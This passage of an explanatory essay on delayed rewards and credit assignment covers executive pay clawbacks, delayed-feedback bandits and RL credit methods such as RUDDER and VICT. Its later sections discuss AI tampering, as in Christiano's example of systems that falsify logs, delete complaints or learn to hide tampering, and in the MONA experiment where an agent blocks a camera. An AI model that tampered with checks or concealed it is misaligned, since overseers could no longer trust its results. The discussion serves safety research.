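Whatever leads a company to adopt a clawback voluntarily may also improve its accounts, which is known as a selection problem. Suppose a board worried about errors replaces the finance chief, strengthens its audit committee and adopts a clawback, all in one year. The company's chance of a restatement then falls from 10% to 5%, while similar companies stay at 10%. Comparing the company with the others would make the clawback appear responsible for the whole improvement, even if the new finance chief had produced all of it.

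Chan and colleagues also considered whether companies with good accounts adopt clawbacks to advertise them. If so, adopters should have had fewer misstatements before adoption as well, but the study did not find this. The test makes advertising a less likely explanation, but it cannot rule out other reforms made at the same time. Auditors who trust a company more may also look less hard for mistakes, and executives facing a clawback may resist correcting them.

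Erkens, Gan and Yurtoglu (2018), in *Not all clawbacks are the same*, examined the wording of 4,464 voluntary clawbacks from 2007 to 2013. They scored each one on how much pay it covered, which employees it applied to, how far it obliged the board to act, how long it lasted and which events triggered it. Companies with strong clawbacks later had fewer restatements and replaced their chief executives less often. Companies with weak ones showed no significant improvement over similar companies without a clawback.

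The difference could mean that executives respond only to a credible threat. But a strong clawback also exposes a chief executive to losses from other people's mistakes, so a board that changed nothing else should have to raise the executive's pay. Pay fell instead, and Erkens and colleagues conclude that strong clawbacks were probably part of a wider reform that also made mistakes less likely. The clawback may have helped, but their data can't separate its effect from that of the other changes.

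In *Clawback Provisions*, Remesal (2018) tried to separate the effect of clawbacks from companies' reasons for adopting them by using directors who sit on more than one board. If one of a director's companies adopts a clawback, another may follow for reasons that have little to do with its own accounts. Adoption was followed by less frequent earnings manipulation at companies that had started with fewer independent directors, which makes a real effect more plausible where managers face little supervision. But a shared director could also bring other reforms along with the clawback.

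### Cautious investment and lower taxes

A clawback that depends on the accounts could affect decisions unrelated to honest reporting. *Clawback Adoptions, Managerial Compensation Incentives, Capital Investment Mix and Efficiency* reports that, after companies adopted clawbacks, managers with strong performance pay moved spending from research to physical assets such as buildings and equipment, and their companies' investment became less efficient.

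One possible reason is that accounts treat spending on research and equipment differently. A company that spends $10 million on research usually deducts the full amount from that year's profit. If it buys a $10 million machine that lasts ten years, it deducts about $1 million a year. An executive who can no longer risk inflating profit can still raise it legally by cutting research.

Cutting taxes is another way to increase profit after tax without any false entry in the accounts. The American Accounting Association's *With fate of Dodd-Frank rule on clawbacks in doubt* describes research in which companies' tax rates fell after they adopted clawbacks. The companies also set up more affiliates in tax havens and paid their auditors more for tax advice. *Will the SEC ever finalize section 954, the clawbacks rule* reports that the research compared 233 adopters with similar companies. Shareholders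 may welcome lower taxes, but clawbacks are supposed to produce more careful reporting.

Both studies look at firms that chose to adopt clawbacks, so the selection problem applies to these unwanted effects too. For example, a board that was already planning to modernise its factories and its tax affairs might adopt a clawback in the same year.

### Companies that had to adopt one

Rule 10D-1 provides better evidence than voluntary clawbacks because it forced companies that had not chosen a clawback policy to adopt one, on a schedule set by the SEC. If those companies then changed more than others did, a board's own decision to improve its accounts is less likely to explain the change.

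Dambra, Pawliczek and Schonberger used this approach in a working paper covering 2019 to 2024, comparing companies that adopted a clawback because of the rule with companies that already had one. The new adopters hired more accountants, paid higher audit fees and published their earnings sooner, according to the Leeds School of Business. Their share prices rose by about 1% to 2% around the SEC's main announcements, which suggests investors expected the benefits to exceed the cost of the extra accountants.

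Audit fees rose here but fell after the voluntary adoptions that Chan and colleagues studied. Both results can be true, because an auditor may charge less to a company that has shown it takes its accounts seriously, while a company that suddenly has to avoid errors may buy more auditing. Audit fees alone are therefore a poor measure of accounting quality.

The researchers found that boards neither raised chief executives' pay nor made less of it depend on results, though critics had expected them to do so to protect the executives. Some companies added performance measures to their pay plans. Dambra told Richter (2025), in *Research suggests SEC rule to curb CEO pay improves financial reporting*, that the findings "should ease regulators' fears about costly side effects".

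One reason pay did not rise may be that executives have so far stood to lose very little. Only about one listed company in 660 recovered pay in 2025. If each of them took back 15% of its executives' bonuses, as Macy's did, the average loss across all listed companies would be about 0.02% of a bonus. Longer deferral, by contrast, delays pay for every affected banker every year, so the rise in pay in the British data is less surprising. Boards may have hired accountants mainly to avoid the embarrassment of a public recovery.

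Companies with earlier clawbacks are an imperfect comparison because they also had to change. Their voluntary policies usually applied only after misconduct, while the new rule does not require it. Their response would make the rule's effect look smaller than it was. Companies that waited until 2022 may have been younger or growing faster and might have hired more accountants anyway, which would make the effect look larger. Companies had also known since 2010 that some rule was coming, so some of the response may have happened before 2019.

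More accountants and audits should lead to fewer errors, but the paper does not yet show that they have. Errors made in 2024 may not be found until 2027 or later. Recent restatement counts are also an unreliable guide, because companies that had used the audit firm Borgers needed new audits, which probably affected the 2024 figures (Ervine, 2026). A fall after that year could be a return to normal.

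Mahmudi's research, summarised in the Weinberg Center's *More Exciting Scholarship from Professor Mahmud*, suggests that mandatory clawbacks help most where managers are powerful, boards are weak and audits are poor. Remesal's results for voluntary clawbacks are similar. Fast-growing companies that spend heavily on research may gain less, because a clawback could discourage worthwhile risks.

### Lost effort and added care

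The Indian experiment delayed pay without producing any new evidence, and officers checked less. In the Bank of England experiments, there was new evidence but no real delay, and people took less risk with no clear loss of effort. Together the experiments suggest that people become more careful because a bad result can cost them money, and that waiting only weakens the incentive. An employer should therefore defer pay only for as long as it expects to learn something, and should expect to pay more to make up for the wait, as the six British banks seem to have done.

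Delayed or recoverable pay makes people more careful in laboratory experiments. The same effect is plausible in the field, but no field study has measured it cleanly. A high target or a contest between colleagues can cancel most of the gain, and a clawback that the board is free to ignore seems to achieve very little. The evidence that delay reduces motivation is stronger for a small payment 90 days away than for a large bonus four years away. To compare the gain in care with the loss of motivation properly, a bank would have to assign similar employees to different deferral periods and track their effort and losses for several years.

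## Whether a late reward can be traced to the action that earned it

Waiting for a result is worthwhile only if the principal can then tell which action produced it. A late result can still be easy to trace, as when a borrower repays a particular loan three years after an officer approved it. But when many other decisions follow the action before the result appears, nobody can say how much the action contributed. What happens during the wait then matters more than its length. A result can be harder to trace when an AI agent takes a hundred steps in ten minutes than when a loan runs untouched for three years.

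### Late results with a label

Researchers study labelled delays through bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only that option's result. They measure the learner's regret, which is how far it falls short of always picking the best single option. In *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (2013), Joulani, György and Szepesvári analysed feedback that arrives late and out of order but is marked with the time of the decision it belongs to. They found that how much delay increases regret depends on whether the options stay the same over time.

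If each late result can be traced to the action that earned it, the delay adds a fixed cost. Suppose a bank tries two rules for screening applicants, and one loses $100 more per loan on average. The bank makes 1,000 loans a year and learns each result after three years, so it makes 3,000 loans before the first result comes in. If it splits them evenly, 1,500 go through the worse rule, at an extra cost of $150,000. After that, results arrive as steadily as they would without a delay, so this cost is the same whether the bank lends for ten years or fifty. Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues (2025) prove a general version in *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback*. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the cost of delay is the largest number of results outstanding at once (3,000 here) times the average gap between an option and the best one ($50 here).

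If the options can change in arbitrary ways, the cost keeps growing. Joulani and colleagues handle this case by running several copies of an ordinary learning method and setting each copy aside until it has received the result of its last decision. With a delay of 99 decisions they need 100 copies, each of which makes only one decision in 100. If the regret of a single copy grows as √n over n decisions, the total is

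100 × √(n/100) = 10√n

which is ten times the regret without a delay. Later methods do somewhat better, but their regret still includes a term that grows with the total delay. A bank faces this problem if bad borrowers learn to imitate good ones, because results from three years ago may say little about how well a rule works now.

The bank may not know whether its applicants are changing. Schlisselberg and colleagues propose an algorithm that starts by treating the options as stable. It still tries rejected options occasionally, and it switches to a more cautious method if the results stop fitting that assumption.

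Training a system by RL adds the difficulty, described earlier, that the labelled decisions come from an older policy. But in all these cases, each result can still be matched to a known decision. The problem gets harder if the bank sees only its total monthly repayments and not who paid. Bandit researchers have also studied this case.

### Finding one effect among many decisions

Now suppose the result has a label, but the label covers a whole series of decisions. One action raises the final result by 1, and each of n later decisions adds independent noise with a variance of 1. The result of a single run then has a variance of n. If a trainer runs each of two options m times, the difference between their average results has a variance of 2n/m. The effect equals two standard errors, a common threshold for telling it apart from chance, when

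1 = 2√(2n/m), or m = 8n

With 10 later decisions, the trainer needs 80 runs of each option to have about a 50% chance of detecting the effect, and with 100 it needs 800. Raising that chance to 80% takes about twice as many runs. At either level, an effect half as large takes four times as many.

The noise may not be independent either. If a recession pushes all n later decisions in the same direction, the variance can reach n² instead of n, and the number of runs needed rises from 800 to 80,000. Trying both options in the same economy helps, because much of the shared noise cancels when the trainer compares them.

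Measuring what happened later and adjusting for it also reduces the number of runs needed. If the trainer can explain 90% of the noise from 100 later decisions, 80 runs are enough instead of 800.

### Monte Carlo and temporal-difference learning

A Monte Carlo method waits until a run ends and credits each action with the whole return that followed it. The average over enough runs is right, but each run's estimate includes the noise from everything that happened after the action, as in the calculation above.

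A temporal-difference method avoids much of the noise by learning from the next step's estimate instead of the final result. If q is the current estimate of an action's value, q′ is the estimate for the next action, r is the immediate reward and α is the learning rate, the update without discounting is

q ← q + α(r + q′ − q)

The weakness is that the effect of a late reward moves back only one step per run. Suppose all estimates start at zero, α is 0.5, and every run ends with a reward of 100. After the first run, the estimate for the last action rises to 50. In the second run, the estimate for the action before it rises to 25. The estimate for the action ten steps before the last doesn't change until the eleventh run, when it rises to only about 0.05. It remains far too low until many more runs have updated it.

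Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) prove in *RUDDER* that the number of updates needed to correct this error grows exponentially with the delay. Eligibility traces, a common remedy, send part of the reward straight back to earlier actions, but that part also shrinks with each step back. With a typical decay factor of 0.9 per step, an action 10 steps back receives 35% of the signal and one 35 steps back receives 2.5%.

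### Moving the reward to the decisive step

RUDDER is short for "return decomposition for delayed rewards". It trains a neural network on completed runs to predict the final return at every step. Each action then receives the change in the prediction as its reward, and a correction at the end makes up any difference from the actual result. For a loan that earns a reward of 1 if the borrower repays, the rewards might look like this:

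| Event | Predicted chance of repayment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Officer checks the accounts and approves the loan | 80% | +0.80 |
| Officer obtains a guarantee | 90% | +0.10 |
| Bank skips the annual review | 70% | −0.20 |
| Bank agrees to lower instalments | 85% | +0.15 |
| Borrower repays | 100% | +0.15 |

The rewards add up to 1, the same as the original reward. If the borrower had defaulted, the last reward would have been −0.85 and the total 0. Because the total always equals the original reward, Arjona-Medina and colleagues can prove that the policies that were best under the late reward are still best under the new rewards. This holds even if the predictions are poor, as long as there is no discounting.

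Better predictions make learning faster. If the predictions are perfect, an action does not change the rewards expected after it, so the trainer can judge the action by its average immediate reward. But the theorem does not guarantee that training will find the best policy.

One of the tests closely resembles the noise calculation. The agent's first action decides whether it receives a bonus at the end, and random events afterwards add to or subtract from the final reward. The table shows how many episodes, or complete runs, each method needed to solve the task, averaged over 100 trials.

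| Delay | RUDDER | Monte Carlo | Q-learning (temporal-difference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 3,520 | 10,921 | 66,141 |
| 35 steps | 3,850 | 50,464 | 383,422 |

When the delay was 3.5 times as long, Monte Carlo needed 4.6 times as many episodes and Q-learning 5.8 times as many, while RUDDER needed 9% more. The task suited RUDDER because its network could observe every random event that affected the reward. A bank can see a recession in its data, but it may never learn that a borrower defaulted because of a divorce.

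The gains were less consistent on 52 Atari video games. RUDDER's average score was higher than an ordinary PPO system's on 29 of them and lower on 23. It improved scores considerably on four games the researchers had picked for their delayed rewards. In *Bowling*, for example, it moved the reward from the end of the game to the actions that steered the ball. Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn that the network has trouble with very long sequences and that wrong predictions can create misleading rewards.

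### Credit for the steps of a language-model agent

Language-model agents have made the problem more pressing. Their runs typically last from 10 to more than 100 turns, often with a single reward at the end, according to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers. Ordinary GRPO gives every action in a run the same credit. If an agent misuses a tool on turn 3 and the run fails as a result, dozens of correct actions after it receive the same penalty as the mistake.

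Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use the model's own hindsight. Their method, HCAPO, shows the model a successful outcome and measures how likely each earlier action now seems. In principle, the credit for an action is the final return multiplied by

ρ = (probability of the action, given the outcome) / (probability of the action beforehand)

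Suppose an agent looking for an apple opens the fridge. If the probability of that action was 0.2 beforehand but 0.6 given that the apple was there, the action gets three times the normal credit. The first probability is hard to calculate for free text, so HCAPO uses the average hindsight score of all the actions in the run instead. It adds the resulting credit to the usual GRPO signal. The extra calculation took about 8% of training time, and the agent's average run on a shopping task fell from about 7.8 steps to 5.8.

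The weakness of this method is that the model assigns credit by how useful each action looks, which may differ from how useful it was. If the model wrongly rates a certain check as important, it will credit that check whenever a run succeeds.

*VICT* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the program that verifies the result to assign credit to individual actions. To verify a flight booking, for example, such a program might check that the booking is complete, the route is right and the price is within budget. VICT links each check to the actions that changed or revealed the relevant fact. If an agent finds the right flight and then books the wrong date, both actions share the ordinary penalty for the failed run, but VICT can add a further penalty to the booking. When it finds no reliable link, it leaves the ordinary credit unchanged.

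In a control test, Li and colleagues attached the checks to random actions and nearly all of the improvement disappeared, which suggests that the links matter. Rewarding the agent directly for each check it passed also worked less well than tracing the checks to actions. But VICT needs a verifier that a programmer can break into separate checks, so it would be hard to use if the verifier were a person's overall impression. Adapting a verifier took 6.5 to 11.5 hours. Li and colleagues point out that a link shows only that an action was relevant to a check, not that the action caused the success.

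A third approach trains a critic, a separate model that predicts the final result from each point in the run. Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, tested how well an ordinary PPO critic could compare actions. They went back to the same point in a task, tried several actions, and ran the task to the end several times after each one. The critic ranked actions fairly well near the end of a task, but its ranking of those furthest from the end was close to random.

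The SCALE method adds a forecast of whether the task will succeed and credits each action with the changes in the forecast that follow it, much as RUDDER does. It gives this credit less weight when the forecasts are poor, and none if they are no better than always predicting the average success rate. Removing this safeguard lowered the score on one tool-use benchmark from 51.75% to 48%.

The next table compares success rates for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. ALFWorld consists of household tasks in a text-based simulation, and in WebShop the agent must buy a product that matches a description.

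| Method | Basis for credit | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Same credit for every action | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| HCAPO | Likelihood of the action given the outcome | 91.4% | 73.8% |
| VICT | Links from actions to the verifier's checks | 93.7% | 83.6% |
| SCALE | Changes in the predicted chance of success | 97.4% | 83.8% |

The scores come from separate papers, so the differences among the last three methods may not mean much. All three did much better than GRPO, which is good evidence that uniform credit wastes information even in short tasks.

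These tasks are much shorter than ones whose outcomes take months. SCALE's agents needed an average of 19 steps on ALFWorld and 7 on WebShop, and Li and colleagues stopped runs after 50 and 15 steps. The simulator returns the result as soon as a run ends, and the trainer can repeat the same task any number of times. By the noise calculation, 19 later decisions require about 150 runs of each option, which are easy to run in a simulator, but a bank might need decades to collect that many comparable large loans.

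The methods also speed up learning only once outcomes are known; they don't make the outcomes arrive sooner. SCALE can't train its forecast without a record of which runs succeeded, and VICT requires the verifier's final verdict. A bank could use these methods to learn more efficiently from five-year-old results, but not to predict in year one how a new kind of loan will turn out.

### When the records cannot settle the question

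Zhang shows that a log of what an agent saw, did and achieved can leave it unclear whether an action helped or did harm, and that collecting more data does not always resolve this.

Suppose a loan officer has a good sense of which borrowers are risky but does not write it down. The officer asks the risky half for a guarantee and lets the others borrow without one. Everyone repays. The records show the same perfect result with and without guarantees, which fits two very different explanations:

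- The guarantees saved the risky loans, half of all the loans, and made no difference to the others.
- The risky borrowers would have repaid anyway, while the cost of a guarantee would have pushed the other half into default.

Requiring a guarantee from everyone would be harmless if the first explanation is right, but disastrous if the second is. The bank could not learn which is right from a million more loans of the same kind, because the officer always uses private judgement to decide who gives a guarantee.

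A trainer with a simulator can test whether an action earned a late reward by restoring the exact situation and trying the other action. Zhang shows that the average difference between such paired runs is an unbiased measure of the action's effect, provided that everything after the action follows the same rules. Giving the agent the same text again does not restore the situation if the environment has changed. A bank cannot rerun a loan from an earlier date, but it could ask for guarantees on some loans chosen at random, or require officers to record their suspicions.

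Zhang classifies critics, AI judges and hindsight ratios as proxies for an action's effect unless researchers have checked them against this kind of experiment. Liu and colleagues ran such a check on the PPO critic and showed that a plausible critic can perform badly.

### Whose bonus to cut

For some employees, a bank can trace results with simple statistics. In the opening example of the two loan officers, 20% of the careless officer's loans defaulted, compared with 2.6% of the careful officer's. With about 25 loans from each, that difference equals two standard errors. The loans have to be of similar types and dates, so that a recession or a poor district does not count against one officer.

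The same method is useless for an executive who approves one large acquisition. It is also hard to use on a business loan that fails after four years, because several people may have shaped the result. One officer may have approved the loan, a colleague extended it, and a manager cancelled the annual review. Some of them may have left, and the person now in charge may have inherited the problem.

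Even if a bank knows exactly what each person did, it may have no clear way to divide a loss among them. Suppose a loan needs signatures from an officer and a reviewer, neither checks the accounts, and the bank loses $20,000. Either of them could have prevented the loss by checking, so each one's carelessness made a difference of $20,000, and the two amounts add up to twice the loss.

In another case, the officer sets the instalments too high and a colleague cancels the borrower's overdraft. If either mistake alone was enough to cause the default, neither person could have saved the loan by acting differently.

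Some methods for AI credit assignment divide results with Shapley values, which average each participant's contribution over every order in which they could have joined. In both examples this gives $10,000 each, which adds up to the loss. But a share of this size can be too small to change behaviour. If the reviewer expects the officer to be careless, a check would save the bank $20,000 but the reviewer only $10,000, so the reviewer has no reason to make a check that costs them more than $10,000.

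A bank that wants to deter carelessness can instead cut each bonus by the full $20,000. British rules partly take this approach by extending cuts beyond the person directly at fault. But the bank then takes $40,000 for a $20,000 loss, which gives it a reason to find more people to blame.

Banks can make the later judgement easier by recording an independent risk team's estimate of the chance of default each time a loan changes hands. The bank could then separate what the first officer did from what a successor did, much as RUDDER separates the steps of a run. The officers should not make these estimates themselves, because a successor who starts with a gloomy forecast will look good if the loan does no worse than expected.

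Whoever reviews the file four years later also knows that the loan failed, which can make a vague warning look much clearer than it was. The bank could mix in files from similar loans that were repaid and not tell the reviewer which loans failed. If the reviewer finds just as many faults in the repaid loans, the faults in the failed loan are weak grounds for cutting anyone's bonus.

Teams of AI agents raise the same questions, because a message from one agent can change everything another does. Zhang counts 56 methods whose main purpose is to assign credit, and only four of them deal with several agents.

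### When the early signal becomes a new target

An early signal can speed up learning, but the agent may then learn to produce the signal instead of the result. RUDDER's correction at the end offers some protection. Suppose neat files have so far come from careful officers, so the predicted chance of repayment rises from 60% to 90% whenever a file is neat. A system that tidies a file without checking anything earns 0.3 straight away, although the true chance is still 60%. The final correction is 0.1 if the borrower repays and −0.9 if not, which averages

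0.6 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 0.9 = −0.3

Tidying the file therefore earns nothing over the whole loan. But this works only if training includes the correction, and a trainer who cannot wait four years for the result has to leave it out. One form of RUDDER has a similar weakness even when the result is available, because it scores an action by its immediate reward alone, and that score is accurate only if the predictions are accurate.

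Other methods add credit without cancelling it later. Li and colleagues acknowledge that VICT doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same. The risk of changing the best policy is small when the final reward arrives minutes later and still counts in full. It is greater with step-by-step approval, which relies on an overseer's forecast that, by design, is never corrected with the outcome.

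Banks are also tempted to use an early signal. Because most defaults in the Indian loan data came early, a bank could settle bonuses after six months instead of three years. That would work well until loan officers started giving new borrowers a six-month payment holiday, which would delay defaults until after the bonuses were settled. To catch this, the bank would have to keep tracking the loans after paying the bonuses and check whether few defaults at six months still meant few defaults at the end.

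## Whether the agent can corrupt the later check

A bank that settles bonuses after three years instead of six months will catch bad loans that a payment holiday kept from defaulting in the first six months, but it also gives loan officers more time to find other ways to hide bad loans. Suppose a borrower is about to miss a payment shortly before the bank settles the officer's bonus. The officer approves a top-up loan, and the borrower uses it to keep paying until the bonus is settled. The records show a healthy loan, although the borrower is deeper in debt. This is tampering, because it changes the measurement of the outcome without improving the outcome.

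The earlier formula for the best waiting time assumed that officers could not hide failures. With d = 0.2 and r = 0.1, it gave a wait of 5.5 years and a cost to the bank of $26,000. If a careless officer can hide half of all failures, evidence builds up half as fast, so the best wait rises to 6.9 years and the cost to $40,000.

Suppose instead that the officer becomes head of the department after four years and can hide every failure from then on. Waiting beyond year four reveals nothing more, so the bank should pay then, at a cost of $27,100. Waiting 5.5 years would cost about $31,500. Tampering can therefore be a reason to wait longer or to pay sooner, depending on whether the agent's power over the check grows with time.

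### Executives who resist a correction

American clawbacks depend on a restatement, and the executives who would lose money help decide whether to issue one. Pyzoha (2015), in *Why do Restatements Decrease in a Clawback Environment?*, tested how they might use that influence in an experiment with 112 senior finance executives, who averaged 20 years' experience. According to Posner (2015), 58% were chief financial officers and the rest were controllers or treasurers.

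Each participant played the finance chief of a company that makes medical machines. The auditor wanted to restate the previous year's accounts because the company had depreciated its equipment too aggressively. The corrected profit would miss analysts' forecasts, so the finance chief would have to repay all of that year's incentive pay. This was $1 million for half of the participants and $2 million for the other half, out of total pay of $2.5 million. Pyzoha also varied whether the auditor had long experience of the industry or very little.

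When the auditor knew the industry, the size of the bonus at stake made almost no difference to whether executives accepted the restatement. When the auditor did not know the industry, executives with the larger bonus were about 40% less likely to accept it than those with the smaller one. Most of those who objected said the auditor's method was subjective.

In an earlier version, *The Effects of Executive Compensation and Auditor Industry Specialization*, Pyzoha (2013) also asked the 60 participants what else they would do. Whatever their pay, they were very likely to ask for the audit firm's national office to get involved and very unlikely to seek the auditors' dismissal. These are ordinary steps in an accounting dispute, so a board would find it hard to tell a self-interested objection from an honest one.

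Every participant faced a clawback, so the experiment cannot show how executives would have behaved without one. No participant risked real money. But the experiment offers a second explanation for the fall in restatements that *The effects of firm-initiated clawback provisions on earnings quality and auditor behavior* found after companies adopted clawbacks. In *Clawbacks Trigger Disputes Between CFOs and Auditors* (Katz, 2015), Pyzoha said that executives are probably preparing accounts more carefully and may also be fighting restatements.

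Suppose a group of companies used to make ten serious accounting errors a year and restated their accounts to correct all ten. After they adopt clawbacks, greater care reduces the errors to eight, but executives persuade their auditors to leave three of those uncorrected. Restatements have fallen from ten to five, although errors have fallen by only a fifth and three sets of accounts are still wrong.

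Auditors may be less of a problem. In three later experiments by Pyzoha and colleagues, a clawback did not affect auditors' willingness to propose a restatement.

Kroos, Schabus and Verbeeten reached a more reassuring conclusion from company records for 2007 to 2013. After companies adopted clawbacks, the link between finance chiefs' bonuses and return on assets became nearly twice as strong. The researchers argue that boards had kept this link weak because finance chiefs also oversee the accounts, and that clawbacks made strengthening it safer. *Clawback Adoptions, Managerial Compensation Incentives, Capital Investment Mix and Efficiency* lists other studies in which executives' pay became more sensitive to reported earnings.

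This shows that boards trusted the accounts more, but not that they were right to. A stronger link also gives the finance chief more to lose from a restatement, which is why executives in Pyzoha's experiment resisted one. However, the link strengthened less at companies with weak financial controls, weak audit committees or powerful chief executives. That makes sense if large bonuses are dangerous mainly where checks are poor.

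### Raising profit without false accounts

Besides cutting research, an executive can raise this year's profit without a restatement by selling goods early. Suppose a company has goods that cost $12 million to make and would sell for $20 million in January. In December it offers a 10% discount, and customers buy them all for $18 million. This year's profit rises by $6 million and next year's falls by $8 million. Shareholders have lost $2 million, but the accounts are correct, so the clawback does not apply.

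In *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management after Voluntary Adoption*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2015) looked for this kind of substitution in 236 pairs of similar companies, one with a clawback and one without. They first measured accruals, the part of profit that differs from cash received and often depends on managers' estimates. Where accruals were unusually high, the excess fell from 7.4% to 5.5% of assets at companies that adopted clawbacks, but only from 7.6% to 7.4% at the others.

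The adopters then made up the difference in other ways. Their spending on research, advertising and administration fell by 2.4% of assets compared with the other companies, and their operating cash flow by 1.4%. Chan and colleagues found no decrease in the two kinds of manipulation combined. The total rose slightly, but the rise was only marginally significant and disappeared when they accounted for differences in executive pay.

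The shift occurred mainly in fast-growing companies and those whose large investors traded frequently, where managers are under more pressure to meet short-term targets. Profits and share returns improved at first, but the gains had disappeared after three years. Deferred pay that depended on later profits could therefore penalise some of the behaviour that a clawback requiring a restatement would not cover.

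Research spending can fall after a company adopts a clawback for reasons other than manipulation. *Clawback Adoptions* cites some researchers who attribute lower investment to less risk-taking or less waste, and others who find no significant change in research spending. But its own evidence of a shift from research to physical assets is harder to explain as part of a longer trend, because the shift disappeared when the researchers used false adoption dates two or three years earlier. The shift also remained at companies that had kept the same chief executive.

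Stricter clawbacks may not solve the problem. Asante-Appiah and Sharma, in *Determinants and Consequences of the Severity of Executive Compensation Clawbacks*, found that severe clawbacks deter restatements but that managers find ways around them. One possible way is to treat an error as a revision, which older clawbacks did not always cover. Thompson (2017) reports that companies making revisions had come to outnumber those making restatements, although that doesn't show that clawbacks caused the change. Rule 10D-1 covers both, but executives can still argue that there was no error.

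### Teaching a system to avoid getting caught

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects a similar substitution in AI systems whose developers penalise tampering they discover later. He made the argument in reply to Barak and Edelman's essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, in which they doubt that AI will gain power through long-range strategy.

Suppose a company trains an AI system to write software. Because running code reveals more than reading it, the company bases the reward on what users report in the first hour. Training then rewards anything that makes that hour look good, including code that falsifies logs or deletes complaints. Weeks later the company discovers the tampering, perhaps because users have stopped coming back, so it labels these cases as failures and trains the system to avoid them.

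The system might learn not to tamper, or it might learn to avoid only the tampering that the company would discover. The company cannot tell which from the cases it has examined, because the system behaves well in all of them. If the system has learned only to avoid discovery, training has given it a reason to think weeks ahead, although the company only wanted good code. If the company keeps correcting every failure it finds, the remaining failures will be those it finds too late to correct or never finds.

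Christiano compares this to overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples without learning the general rule. It could happen even if the company never trains on the late discoveries. Suppose 95% of candidate systems pursue only results within the next hour and 5% pursue longer-term goals. The short-term systems tamper whenever that helps within the hour, and the company rejects them when it finds out. The longer-term systems behave well for now, so the company keeps them.

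A simple calculation shows how a penalty can remove one kind of tampering and leave another. Suppose successful tampering earns a system 1 extra point, and the trainer replaces that point with a penalty P when it discovers the tampering, which happens with probability q. Tampering pays on average when

1 − q > qP, or q < 1/(1 + P)

With a penalty of 9, tampering raises the agent's expected reward if the chance of discovery is below 10%. Tampering that the trainer discovers 60% of the time loses 5 points on average, but more careful tampering with a 2% chance of discovery gains 0.8. A penalty of 99 would deter both, and a trainer can set one that high because limited liability doesn't cap a model's losses, though no penalty can deter tampering that is never discovered.

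Edelman, who posts on the forum LessWrong as benedelman, replied that almost perfect cover-ups would be very difficult even for an AI more capable than people, and that some of the damage would be noticed and alarm the company. Edelman also expects much of the harm to fall on whoever uses the system, as it does when an employee is dishonest. Companies would then have a stronger reason to fix the problem than they have to reduce pollution, which mostly harms others.

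Edelman also doubts that training would favour long-term goals, and expects a system with a suitable short-term goal to perform better. Such a system can improve gradually over many attempts, while one with a long-term goal has to work out, during each attempt, that doing the task well serves its own purpose.

Christiano agreed that tampering would cost companies money, but thought they could quickly train away any problem common enough to affect profits. He fears this response because complaints would stop whether the system had learned not to tamper or to hide its tampering. Noticing the tampering therefore helps only if the company also investigates the cause and repairs the check.

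Christiano's "wild guess" was a 40% chance of a significant problem of this kind if developers kept using roughly the same methods. Edelman's reply gives a reason to think undetected tampering is less likely at first, but it doesn't explain how a company would know that its correction had worked.

### The camera and the two boxes

Google DeepMind's MONA experiments show how planning further ahead can give an agent a reason to tamper. In the small grid game mentioned earlier, an agent earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 for each step it takes. The game ends when a camera detects a box going in. There are two boxes, and an agent that uses one to block the camera's view can push both in and score twice.

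The honest solution earns 0.90 if it takes 10 steps. Blocking the camera and pushing in both boxes earns 1.70 if it takes 30 steps. If 20 of those steps fall between blocking the camera and pushing in the second box, an agent that counts rewards only 10 steps ahead gains nothing from blocking the camera.

Farquhar and colleagues varied how far ahead the agent counted. In general form, it maximised

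r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + γr(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + … + γᴹr(sᵢ₊ᴹ, aᵢ₊ᴹ) + the overseer's approval of the next action

where M is the number of extra steps. With accurate approval, an agent that looked only at the current step did the task properly, and cheating appeared as the horizon grew. When the researchers added errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with large errors, some horizons produced good work without cheating.

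That is encouraging, but the researchers could find those horizons because they could see the whole grid. A developer who sees only the score would see it keep rising when the agent starts to cheat.

A short horizon also fails if the approval depends on the result. In another experiment, Farquhar and colleagues trained a short-sighted agent on the first step of a task. They had a separate, fixed model finish the task and based the agent's approval on the final score. The agent soon learned to influence the other model in a way that exploited a flaw in that score. Although the agent wasn't rewarded for its own later actions, its approval depended on the other model's actions, which took their place.

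### The disagreement over hindsight

On this evidence, Farquhar and colleagues reject the hindsight method that Liang and colleagues used for the shopping chatbot. They argue that for future systems far more capable than people, it will be safer to reward actions based on foresight alone and address exaggeration in other ways, such as giving overseers AI tools that help them check answers.

The two groups worry about different kinds of agent. The shopping chatbot cannot change the product or the simulator, so judging its advice in hindsight removes its reason to exaggerate. An agent that works for days on a company's computers may be able to change both the result and the evidence for it. Liang and colleagues did not test such an agent, and the MONA experiments did not test advice to real customers.

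They also differ on how much a judge can learn from a good result. Suppose an AI proposes an unusual company structure that would make large profits through fraud. Filan (2025) points out that an overseer has no reason to approve the proposal unless they foresee the profits, and will refuse if they foresee the fraud. The danger comes from an overseer who foresees the profits but not the fraud, and people are in that position when they see the outcome but not how the AI achieved it.

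Lindner, one of MONA's developers, thought people who reason through a plan were unlikely to predict its result without understanding how it would come about, but accepted that a prediction market could. Traders would bet on whether the profits would appear without having to explain how. Filan suggested another case, in which the AI hands the job to a second program. The overseer may know that the program will reach its target but be unable to predict the steps it will take.

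Simulating an outcome still has the advantage that the overseer can judge it before being affected by it. Filan imagined an AI that makes a chemical which leaves its overseer woozy and contented. An overseer who had taken it might happily approve, but Lindner noted that someone who first saw a simulation of themselves taking it and then approving would be more suspicious. This favours Liang and colleagues' method over waiting for the real result, although a very accurate simulator would still reproduce any reward for cheating.

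The two positions conflict once an agent can prepare the evidence that people will later see. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for most AI systems of early 2025, so the positions were compatible for a shopping chatbot of that time.

### Keeping the verifier out of reach

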